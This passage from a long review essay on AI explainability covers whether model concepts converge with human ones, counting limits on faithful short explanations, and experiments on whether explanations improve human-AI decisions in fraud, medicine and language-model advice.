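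The concepts may not be entirely new. Schut and colleagues found that the concept behind the bishop puzzle was strongly related to the familiar ideas of space and recapture. They suggest that AlphaZero differs from people partly in which concepts it applies to a position and how it combines them. If so, a grandmaster may need to learn a new combination of old chunks, which is easier than learning a new chunk from nothing. The researchers taught the concepts by example, without naming them, so the study can't show whether names would have helped. It is still the most direct evidence that people can learn from concepts found inside a superhuman system, though the learners were among the best players in the world.

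### Do concepts converge as models improve?

The opposing view is that the overlap will grow without any teaching. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. To compare two networks, they find the k items that each network represents as most similar to a given item, then calculate the share of these neighbours that the two networks have in common. Among 78 vision models, the ones that solved more tasks also shared more neighbours with each other. Better language models also shared more neighbours with vision models when compared on Wikipedia images and their captions, even when the language models had trained only on words and the vision models only on pictures.

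Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect this. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for one, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove convergence for an idealised learner that judges whether two observations tend to occur together. The similarity it learns between a and b is

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + constant.

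If two things each appear in 10% of scenes and together in 5%, they co-occur five times as often as they would by chance, and the first term is log 5, or about 1.6. A learner that sees photographs and one that reads perfect descriptions of them would find the same frequencies, and therefore the same similarities. In real data, the co-occurrence of colours in images and in text yields roughly the layout of human colour perception. But the proof requires each kind of data to capture everything about the events, and a photograph cannot convey a statement like "I believe in the freedom of speech".

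Agreement between language and vision models reached only 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, meaning that fewer than two in ten nearest neighbours matched. This is still well above chance, which would be about 0.01 with the ten neighbours and 1,024 items that later researchers used to repeat the test.

Researchers disagree about how much of the structure is shared. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, noticed that large models can look alike by accident, because they have more dimensions and more pairs of layers to search for the best match. They shuffled the items to find the score τ that unrelated data rarely exceed, then rescaled each observed score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), with negative results set to zero. After this correction, the correlation between language models' ability and a popular measure of their overall similarity fell from 0.86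 to 0.45, while the correlation between ability and shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. More capable models therefore seem to agree more on which things are close together, but not on how far apart everything is.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove a real trend, because picking the best of many layers raises the chance level by different amounts in different models. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend in overall similarity kept its direction. They consider overall convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that models share relations among items at both small and large scales, but agree much less on exact distances. However, Shi and colleagues found that this paper's large-scale measure mostly captures which item is nearest to each item.

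Models may represent their inputs similarly but reason differently, as language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters did in *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026). Untrained models were more alike (a similarity score of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so some of the resemblance comes from shared design rather than from learning about the world.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that statistical similarity can't establish what a representation is about. Two classifiers might both group the same wolf photographs together, one because of the wolves and the other because of the snow. Each photograph would have the same nearest neighbours in both classifiers, even though the concepts differ. Telling the concepts apart requires new cases, such as a wolf on grass.

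The convergence results also mostly compare models with other models. Two networks could converge on the same twelve-input fraud pattern even if analysts had no word for it. Comparisons with brains are more relevant, and recent ones are less encouraging. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) compared vision networks with recordings from a part of the primate brain that recognises objects. EVA-02, a network from 2023 with superhuman accuracy, matched the recordings no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019. But a network may use a different visual strategy and still have concepts that people could learn.

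Hewitt and colleagues respond to the convergence view by arguing that the gap seemed to narrow only while machines were approaching human ability. They expect superhuman systems to widen it, because people by definition don't yet know how to do what only those systems can do. But superhuman ability doesn't always require new concepts. A chess engine can beat a grandmaster with ordinary concepts and a much deeper search, and Schut and colleagues list computing power as one source of superhuman play. The origin of the training data also matters, since AlphaZero learned without human data, while language models learn largely from human text. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) argues that current AI systems inherit their concepts from their training data. If that is right, an assistant that reads loan files may have few machine-only concepts, while a system that learns by trial and error,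 or from measurements no one has interpreted, may have more.

### The observation that would decide it

A version of the grandmaster experiment with proper controls, run on a model that operators use, could settle whether that model's concepts have human counterparts. Researchers would choose internal features that strongly affect the model's decisions and divide the operators into three groups. One group would read the best available description of a feature in ordinary words, another would study cases chosen to illustrate the feature, and a control group would study equally difficult cases chosen at random. All three groups would then predict the model's output for new cases where it depends on the feature, including some without the things that usually appear alongside the feature, like the wolf on grass.

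If operators predict the output as well from the description alone as from the chosen cases, the concept has a human counterpart or people can assemble one from concepts they know. If only the chosen cases help, people lack the concept but can learn it, and it is worth naming with a new word. If neither group does better than the control group, but a second network learns the concept from the same cases, those operators probably could not learn it in the time they had. The most important measurement would be how much of the model's behaviour depends on each kind of feature, because an unlearnable feature that affects half of all fraud scores matters far more than one that affects one in a thousand.

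## Whether an explanation can be both faithful and short

Even if analysts know every concept a fraud detector uses, a faithful explanation of one score may involve too many concepts for them to follow. Afroogh and colleagues call this the deep-superficial paradox. A deep explanation follows the model's computation but overloads the reader. A superficial one, such as a bar chart of important inputs, is easy to follow but omits or misreports much of what the model did, and readers still believe they understand the model.

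Afroogh and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations of complex models can't be both faithful and understandable. They don't measure how much faithfulness an explanation loses at a given length. A model that consists of three rules doesn't have this conflict, because listing the rules explains it exactly. How severe the conflict is depends on how much structure a model's behaviour has.

### A counting argument

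A model that answers yes or no on the basis of ten true-or-false facts has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs. It can give either answer to each input, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible models, a number with 309 digits, and specifying an arbitrary one takes 1,024 bits.

Suppose an explanation is a sequence of seven chunks, in line with Miller's estimate, drawn from 1,000 that the reader knows. Each chunk carries log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, so seven carry about 70. There are 1,000⁷ = 10²¹ such explanations, and none can be exact for two different models, so at most one model in 10²⁸⁷ has an exact one. An arbitrary model would need about 103 chunks for an exact explanation. If readers can handle only four chunks at once, as more recent estimates suggest, the capacity falls to 40 bits.

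A model can have a short exact explanation only if it has structure. For example, the rule "Yes if at least six of the ten facts are true" gives the answer for all 1,024 combinations of ten true-or-false facts. A trained model must have some structure to handle new cases, but describing that structure may still take hundreds of chunks.

Allowing some errors doesn't help much with arbitrary models. Rao (2025) argues in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that any short explanation of a random yes-or-no function will almost certainly be wrong for at least a quarter of the inputs. The same method gives a stricter limit in the ten-fact example. There is less than a 1 in 5,000 chance that even one of the 10²¹ explanations is right for more than two-thirds of the combinations. For comparison, guessing would be right for about half of them.

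Rao states the theorem for explanations almost as long as the full table of answers, which can't be correct, because someone who listed 60% of the answers and guessed the rest would be wrong only about 20% of the time. The proof works for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length, which is roughly 180 bits here and more than enough for seven chunks.

### Limits for models with structure

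For models in general, Rao uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that behaves exactly as the model does. Any explanation appreciably shorter than that program must give the wrong output for at least one input. This follows almost directly from the definition, because a shorter program that was always right would be the shortest. The result is hard to use in practice because no general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody knows how short an exact description of a given large network could be. One wrong output among billions also might not matter.

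Rao also examines how the length of an explanation grows with the number of inputs. If a model's score changes smoothly, a description can divide the range of possible inputs into small boxes and give one score for each. Suppose every input runs from 0 to 1, the scores of any two cases differ by no more than the distance between them, and an error of 0.1 is acceptable. The description then needs 5 boxes for one input, 729 for three, and about a trillion for ten.

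Those numbers guarantee the accuracy for any such model, but many models need far less. A score that is a weighted sum of ten inputs needs only ten weights and a constant. Real data also rarely fill the whole range. In Rao's example, data with 1,000 inputs vary along only about 10 dimensions, so the number of boxes grows as it would for 10 inputs.

Rao derives a trilemma from these results: regulators can't combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can follow, and negligible error. The proof gives no useful estimate of how large the error must be. Even so, a rule that requires explanations should state how much error it tolerates, and for which cases. A summary that matches the fraud detector on 95% of payments might be good enough for planning staff rotas but not for blocking a customer's card, where Rudin's objection to partly faithful explanations applies.

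Suzuki and Wang connect the length of an explanation to the quality of the model. Leaving out a constant and a small logarithmic term, their inequality is

L|e| + log₂(1/Q(y|x)) ≥ C(y|x),

where |e| is the number of characters in a completely faithful explanation of how the model responds to input x, and L is the number of bits per character. Q(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to the output y, and C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. Anyone with the explanation can compute the model's probabilities, and then needs only about log₂(1/Q) more bits to pick out y. The explanation and those extra bits together amount to a program for producing y, so they can't be shorter than the shortest one.

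Suppose a picture takes a million bits to specify even given its caption, and a good image generator gives this picture a probability of 1 in 2⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. A completely faithful explanation of how the generator responds to the caption then needs about 400,000 bits, or about 57,000 characters at 7 bits each. A worse generator would give the picture a lower probability, so its explanation could be shorter.

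For a yes-or-no decision, the inequality rules out almost nothing, because a program that prints "yes" is very short. The definition of faithfulness for single cases is also weak here. "The detector gives this payment a 0.91 probability of fraud" counts as completely faithful because it states the output probabilities for that input, but it doesn't tell an analyst why the probability is high. Suzuki and Wang point out that the model's internal values can be treated as part of its output, which makes the requirement much stricter. Their result therefore matters more for image generators, chatbots and accounts of a network's inner workings than for the decisions of a simple classifier. They recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application, and leave the limits on partly faithful explanations to future work.

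### What new chunks cost a reader

These results measure explanations in bits, but two explanations with the same number of bits may not be equally hard to read. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, compared several kinds of complexity in experiments with people. They used decision sets about imaginary aliens so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. In one domain, a system recommended food to suit an alien's preferences in various settings. In the other, it used the same logic to recommend medicines for an alien's symptoms.

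Participants saw some observations about an alien, the system's rules, and a dictionary that listed, for example, which foods were grains. They had three tasks:

- Simulation: choose a recommendation that satisfies the rules.
- Verification: check whether a given recommendation agrees with the rules.
- Counterfactual reasoning: decide whether changing one observation would change whether the recommendation is right.

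The researchers wrote the rules by hand to control each kind of complexity. To vary length, they used 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each line's output. To vary chunks, they included 1, 3 or 5 newly defined concepts, each a combination of conditions. They either named each concept and used the name in the rules, or wrote out the combination wherever it was needed. To vary repetition, they made each condition appear 2, 3, 4 or 5 times.

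Lage and colleagues tested each of the three variations in both domains, recruiting 150 people online for each of the six experiments. Many rushed through for the payment, so the researchers kept only those who passed a set of practice questions, then removed six more who took over five minutes on a single question. This left 367 of the 900 people, with between 52 and 70 in each experiment. The table shows how much longer correct answers took.

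| Change to the explanation | Recipes | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more new chunk | 5.9 s | 6.0 s |
| Naming the chunks instead of writing them out | 7.9 s | 13.0 s |
| One more term in each output | 1.6 s | 2.4 s |
| One more line | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
| One more appearance of each condition | 0.9 s | 1.9 s |

Adding chunks and naming them had statistically significant effects in both domains, but repetition had no significant effect in either. The effects of length were significant in only one domain, which is recipes according to the paper's text, though its figures suggest medicines. People also rated explanations with more chunks as harder to use.

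None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so harder explanations slowed people down instead of causing errors. In their pilot studies, time pressure made people much less accurate, so an analyst with a long queue might make more mistakes. Counterfactual questions took about 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions and produced more errors, which is a problem for operators who want to know "Why not something else?"

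Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) had predicted that names would save time by replacing long clauses. But in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, an earlier version of the study that tested only verification, each new named chunk added 8.44 seconds in one domain and 4.6 in the other.

The new names may have slowed readers because each one made them consult two lines, the definition and the rule that uses it, instead of one long line. The names themselves may also have been unhelpful. In an example from Narayanan and colleagues, "windy" meant that an alien was checking the news or coughing, so a reader had to look up the definition and ignore the word's usual meaning. Each question was also about a different alien, so people had little reason to remember anything from the last one. The researchers' "chunks" were therefore new definitions, which people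 couldn't yet handle as single items the way they handle familiar words. The experiment is good evidence that new vocabulary slows readers at first, but it doesn't show whether familiar vocabulary would help. Lage and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Schmid and colleagues in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made people faster.

The comparison between chunks and lines is also uneven, because every question required all the chunks, but readers could skip lines that didn't apply. Readers probably spent some of the six seconds per chunk on an extra step of reasoning. A long explanation that people can skim may be easier to use than a short one in which every part depends on another.

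### Counting chunks in charts

*COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) introduced Cognitive-GAM, a model designed around how much a reader can take in. It is a compromise between generalised additive models, which have a curve for each input, and sparse linear models, which have one weight for each of a few inputs. It keeps curves for some inputs, reduces others to single weights, and drops the rest.

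To compare the reading effort, they counted visual chunks. A curve that rises, falls and rises again has two turning points, which divide it into three sections, so it counts as three chunks. The total load is

curved sections + α × straight-line graphs + β × bars,

where each bar shows one weight. Abdul and colleagues estimated α and β by timing 305 people as they studied charts in order to memorise them. They put α at 1.83, so a straight-line graph counts for more than a section of a curve. They put β at 0.686, but this appears to compare a bar with a straight-line graph. Measured against a curved section, as the formula requires, their regression gives about 1.2.

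Turning points may also not be the right thing to count. For a given number of curves, the regression associated more sections with shorter reading times. But in the charts people saw, the number of sections rose almost in step with the number of curves, so the data could hardly separate their effects. The number of graphs may matter more than their shape. The regression explained only about a third of the variation in the logarithm of reading time.

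In the main experiment, three models predicted house prices in Boston. Of the 1,858 people who tried to take part, 398 passed a chart-reading test. (The sizes reported for the three groups add up to 381.) Each person studied one model's charts and then drew some of the relationships from memory. They then estimated, with the charts back on the screen, how much the price would change if one factor changed.

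People read COGAM's charts about as quickly as the linear model's, and faster than the full set of curves. They also remembered the two simpler explanations better. But they answered questions about changes most accurately with the full set of curves, followed by COGAM and then the linear model. They could read an answer off a curve but had to multiply to get one from a bar, and some found the negative weights confusing. For operators who can keep an explanation in view, more chunks may therefore be better if each one takes less work to use. Nearly four in five applicants failed the test, so the participants were unusually good with charts.

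All three explanations were faithful to their models, because each chart showed the model's own curves or weights. Simplifying the explanation meant simplifying the model, which could make its predictions less accurate. Abdul and colleagues built many versions of COGAM for four datasets. For some datasets, some versions were as accurate as the full additive model and no harder to read than the linear one. For other datasets, easier charts meant worse predictions. This fits the counting argument, because how much a model can shrink depends on the structure of the problem.

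### Ways around the limit

A large model can have a short, exact explanation for a single case. A balanced decision tree with 1,024 endpoints contains 1,023 tests, but each case passes through only ten. Rao argues similarly that one number can describe a smooth model's score near a given case, because the score barely changes there. The proof is sound only for small neighbourhoods around the case.

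Explaining one case at a time leaves out how the model behaves on other cases. An analyst who has read the paths for 20 payments has seen at most 2% of the tree and may not realise that the next payment takes a different path. To test whether such explanations help people form a useful mental model, researchers could give one group of operators explained cases for several weeks and another group the same cases and outputs without explanations, then ask both groups to predict the model's output for new cases without help. If the first group did better only on cases similar to those it had seen, the explanations would not have taught it how the model behaves in general.

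Nesting shows the whole model while limiting how much a person reads at once, but the explanation still contains just as much information. Seven headings with seven items each cover 49 details, and a third level covers 343. The 103 chunks needed for an arbitrary ten-fact model would fill 15 screens of up to seven chunks, plus four screens of headings, and the headings would have no real pattern to summarise. Nesting works better when people can understand the parts separately, which Sokol and Vogt say is possible for decision trees and additive models even when they are large.

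Nested explanations take extra time, and anyone who reads only the top level gets a superficial one. An experiment could present the same rules to three groups as a flat list, nested under familiar names, or nested under invented names. The test cases should include exceptions, where the heading suggests the wrong answer. If nesting works, the group with familiar names should be faster than the group with the flat list and just as accurate on the exceptions.

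Exploration lets users choose which details to see. An analyst can change the amount of a payment, run the detector again and see exactly how the score changes. But even if each of 30 inputs has only one alternative value, there are 30 single changes to try, 435 pairs, and more than a billion combinations. An analyst who changes one input at a time will miss an effect that appears only when two change together, so exploration does not guarantee that users find what matters. To test how well it works, researchers could train a detector in which a foreign payment raises the score only if the shop is also new to the customer. They could then compare how many analysts discover this rule by exploring with how many learn it from a fixed explanation in the same amount of time. By logging the changes each analyst tried, they could distinguish those who never tested the combination from those who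 misread the result.

Training people to read explanations makes the explanations shorter by giving readers more chunks. Enlarging their general vocabulary helps slowly, since seven chunks from a vocabulary of a million carry about 140 bits, only twice as many as seven from a vocabulary of 1,000. A word for a pattern that the model uses can help much more. Specifying an arbitrary pattern across twelve yes-or-no inputs takes a table of 4,096 answers, but an analyst who has learned the pattern can read its name as one item. The analyst still has to absorb that information, but does so before reading the explanation.

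Smith's drills with binary digits showed that practice can create such chunks. Sokol and Vogt say that research on explainable AI has paid little attention to this effect, and name the study by Lage and colleagues as the most relevant work. However, that study varied how often a condition appeared within one explanation, not how much people practised with the same concepts over time.

Training people to use named chunks takes time, and a name can become misleading when developers retrain the model. To test whether training works, researchers could have one group repeat the alien tasks with the same named chunks every day for two weeks, while a second group practises with the chunks written out in full. If the extra 8 to 13 seconds for names disappeared and people remained accurate on new cases, training would have turned the definitions into usable chunks. The researchers could then change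 what one name stands for, as retraining might, and count the mistakes people make before they notice.

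## Whether explanations improve operators' decisions

An analyst who has learned every named chunk in an explanation may still block the wrong payments. The alien experiments measured how quickly people worked through a set of rules, but an operator has to decide whether to act on an AI's answer. An explanation improves that decision only if it helps the operator reject wrong answers without rejecting right ones.

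### How to score a person and an AI together

Suppose an AI gives the right answer in 80 of 100 cases, each with two possible answers. An operator corrects 10 of its 20 errors but overrides 5 of its correct answers, so together they get 85 right:

joint score = AI's score + errors corrected − correct answers overridden.

Then the AI starts giving persuasive explanations, and the operator overrides it less often. The operator now corrects only 2 of its errors and overrides 1 correct answer, so the joint score falls to 81. A study that measured only acceptance of the AI's correct answers would show an improvement, because the operator now accepts 79 of those 80 answers instead of 75.

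Complementary performance means that a person and an AI together do better than either alone. An operator who would get 75 cases right alone achieves it with or without the explanations. An operator who would get 83 right alone achieves it only without the explanations, and would do better to ignore the AI when they are shown.

Explanations can also raise the joint score just by persuading operators to agree with the AI more often. Suppose the AI would score 80 alone, and a less skilled operator corrects 10 of its errors but overrides 25 of its correct answers, for a joint score of 65. If explanations cut these numbers to 2 and 5, the joint score rises 12 points to 77, still below the AI's 80. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier studies reporting benefits from explanations had tested AI systems that were more accurate than the people using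 them. In one study of predicting low blood oxygen, people scored 0.66 alone, the AI 0.81, and the two together 0.78, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Many researchers measure appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object that this measure judges people by luck as well as skill. If an AI predicts that two identical loan applicants will repay and one of them defaults, an officer who followed both predictions counts as having relied on the AI appropriately once and inappropriately once, although nothing distinguished the two cases. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether a person follows the AI when it is more likely than that person to be right.

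People can rely on an AI exactly when it is right and still make poor decisions. In one example, two people sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time, and its explanations let them recognise exactly when it is right. The person who is 80% accurate alone reaches 82%, and the one who is 50% accurate alone reaches 55%. Measures of reliance help explain how well a person and an AI perform together, but they can't replace measuring that performance directly.

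### Experiments with the general public

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) recruited 300 people online to make 50 decisions each. Half the participants used census data to predict whether someone had a high income, and half used the COMPAS data to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. Within each half, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw an AI's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction and a short rule explaining it. The rule listed facts that guaranteed the AI's prediction, whatever the other facts were. All participants learned the right answer after each decision.

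The AI was right about 84% of the time on income and 69% on reoffending. Its predictions made people more accurate on income, but adding the rules made no significant difference. On reoffending, neither the predictions nor the rules helped significantly. Of the 200 people who saw predictions, only 14 were more accurate than their AI, 10 without the rules and 4 with them. Those numbers are too small to show that the rules did harm. People followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some ability to notice its errors, but the rules didn't improve that ability.

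People can add little to the decisions of an AI that is much more accurate than they are, so Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. For the reviews, participants earned five cents for each correct decision and a bonus if they scored above 90%, which nobody could do just by copying the AI.

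Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted either words that LIME found influential or phrases that a researcher had picked. For logic questions, it was a short argument adapted from a test-preparation book. On the beer reviews, people averaged 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when LIME's highlights were added. In all three tasks, people working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations never improved their accuracy significantly. The explanations that researchers wrote or chose didn't help either, so LIME's faults can't be the whole reason.

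The averages combined two opposing effects. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much as in the example of the 100 cases. For book reviews, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues think this is because most people could recognise the AI's mistakes on those reviews without help, and so learned to rely on it less.

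They also tested explanations that gave the case for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed less often with its uncertain answers, but their final accuracy didn't improve significantly. A person who doubts the AI's answer still has to find the right one.

### Clinicians and biased advice

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a study by Jabbour, Sjoding, Wiens and colleagues (2023) of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. The researchers asked each clinician to judge two cases without AI, three with a standard AI model, and three with a model whose predictions were systematically biased.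 About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps explaining the models' predictions.

Accuracy without AI was 73.0%. Adding the reported changes to that baseline gives the following results.

| | No heatmap | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased AI | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points even without heatmaps, so the heatmaps didn't cause the harm, but they also did little to prevent it. Clinicians using the biased AI were 2.3 points more accurate with heatmaps than without, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so heatmaps might slightly worsen the harm or undo more than half of it. With the standard AI, heatmaps raised accuracy by 1.5 points.

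Other medical studies have also found that explanations have small effects. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time working alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with a heatmap as well. The last increase wasn't significant, and since the surgeons always saw the heatmap last, it could have come from another look at the scan.

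In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs for 16 patients each. AI suggestions strongly influenced the doses, but explanations listing the important inputs didn't increase that influence. Doctors' own reports of how useful the explanations were didn't predict whether the explanations had affected their prescriptions.

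*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a more favourable result, but the study included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. In such a test, any explanation that made people agree with the AI more often would appear to help, even if it would also make them accept every error.

### Averages across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in performance using Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23).

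People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). In one experiment that used the same interface for several tasks, the AI was 73% accurate on both fake hotel reviews and bird photographs. People were 55% accurate on the reviews, and the two together were 69% accurate. On the photographs, people were 81% accurate and the two together were 90% accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

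Explanations made no significant difference to these results, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers put less emphasis on them. This suggestion goes somewhat further than the evidence allows, because the results varied far more than chance would explain. Explanations could have helped in some tasks and done harm in others, leaving an average effect near zero.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same studies and found that the effect of explanations may depend on whether people get feedback about which decisions were correct. A typical study gave people 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback. When people had explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did clearly worse than the better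 of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.3), though the estimate was uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

This is plausible, but no study in the set varied feedback experimentally, and only 24 results came from conditions with both feedback and explanations. Researchers may also give feedback more often in tasks where people and AI work well together. Both Alufaisan et al. and Bansal et al. gave feedback after every decision, but neither team found a significant benefit from explanations. Bansal's participants outperformed the AI when they had both feedback and explanations, but those who saw the AI's confidence without explanations did just as well. Someone comparing results across studies could wrongly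 attribute that success to the explanations.

In many jobs, operators also get little feedback on their decisions. A fraud analyst may learn within weeks whether a customer disputed a payment, but a judge who detains a defendant never finds out whether that person would have committed a crime if released.

### Explanations from language models

Language models can write a fluent argument for almost any answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people used a model's replies to answer questions, and the researchers varied whether the replies were correct and whether they included explanations or sources. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. They also made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question, which might have exposed a mistake.

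Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found more encouraging results in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from descriptions and scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis, and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list.

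Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify the model's errors. Their figures support this when they compare the reasoning with the ranked list, but not when they compare it with the bare diagnosis. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model when the model was wrong. (For the list, this means the diagnosis at the top.)

| Output | Wrong diagnosis followed |
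|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30.4% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was also wrong. Radiologists who saw the reasoning therefore rejected bad advice about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. Some of their advantage came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning and on 15 when it didn't. Radiologists who saw the reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for the correctness of the advice. But the reasoning had no significant effect among cases on which the model was consistently right or consistently wrong in all formats. The researchers point out that this comparison leaves out the cases in which the AI's help made the most difference. The model alone did better than every group of radiologists, so none achieved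 complementary performance.

The result for ranked lists is relevant to Miller's proposal to show evidence for several hypotheses. A list of five possibilities steers people towards the first and may also make them overlook a sixth. Unlike Miller's evaluative AI, though, the lists included only short justifications and didn't start from the radiologist's own hypotheses.

### Changing a decision already made

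Operators often have an opinion before they see the AI's answer. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed 283 people's predictions of whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made an initial prediction in each of 15 cases, then saw the AI's suggestion and made a final one. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, just below that of the AI, which was right in 11 of the 15 cases (73%).

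When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. They switched 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong, so they had only a limited ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Some participants saw which facts about the student had influenced the AI's answer, either highlighted in the data table, shown in a bar chart or described in text. Compared with no explanation, the bar chart multiplied the odds of switching by about 5 and the text by about 6.5. Highlighting had no significant effect, although it was meant to convey the same kind of information.

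People with no experience of AI found the text especially convincing. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its suggestion 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. People with experience switched 51.1% and 36.9% of the time, respectively. Comparisons between types of explanation need some caution, because the researchers scripted the AI's suggestions for the groups with highlighting or no explanation but used a trained model for the groups with charts or text.

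### Why the benefits are so small

One account is that people don't engage with explanations. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of the participants shown it didn't comply. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation. But in the case with the hidden instruction, the AI had agreed with everyone's first choice, so they had little reason to read on. Some may also have read the instruction and refused to give an answer they knew was wrong. People took about twice as long when the AI disagreed with them, which suggests that they read selectively.

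Inattention does not fully explain why people missed errors. People spent about four times as long on text explanations as on suggestions with no explanation, but the text mostly made newcomers to AI more willing to change their decisions, without making people better at spotting errors.

That fits another account, in which explanations persuade people whether or not the AI's answer is correct. The results for beer reviews, logic questions and language models also support this account. But explanations don't always persuade. They didn't make participants in Alufaisan and colleagues' study follow the AI more often, and they didn't change the intensive care doctors' doses any more than the AI's suggestion alone did.

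Fok and Weld propose that explanations fail because they don't let people check the answer. In their main example, an AI says that a maze has a route to the exit and draws it. Finding a route can take a long search, but a person can follow the drawn line in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. Highlighted words in a film review don't allow such a quick check. The AI may call a review positive and highlight its praise for the special effects, but the reviewer may later call the film terrible. The highlights look reasonable, but the reader must read the whole review to know whether the answer is right.

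By this account, faithfulness matters less for a single decision than it might seem. If the line an AI draws through a maze reaches the exit, the answer is right even if the AI found it by some other method. An operator might learn from a faithful list of weights exactly how the AI reached its answer, but not whether the answer is true. An operator may also wrongly reject a correct answer because the explanation exposes bad reasoning behind it.

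To support their theory, Fok and Weld classified 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. It did in five tasks, and all five showed complementary performance, meaning that people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Three of the other 24 tasks also showed complementary performance, but they did so even without explanations. However, the results were already known when Fok and Weld classified the tasks, and an explanation that helped may seem, in hindsight, to have made the answer easier to check.

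Their account still explains more than the others, partly because it can include them. An operator who can't check an explanation has little reason to read it closely, and one who does read it can judge it only by how plausible it seems. The account also explains why explanations were unlikely to help people predict income or reoffending, since no list of facts about a defendant can establish what that person will do in the next two years.

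### Where explanations have helped

The five successes involved mazes, quiz questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, and two sets of multiple-choice questions for which people could interact with the AI. People only needed to know what counts as a valid route or a relevant sentence. For example, a sentence from a trusted source naming Ulm is enough to answer where Einstein was born.

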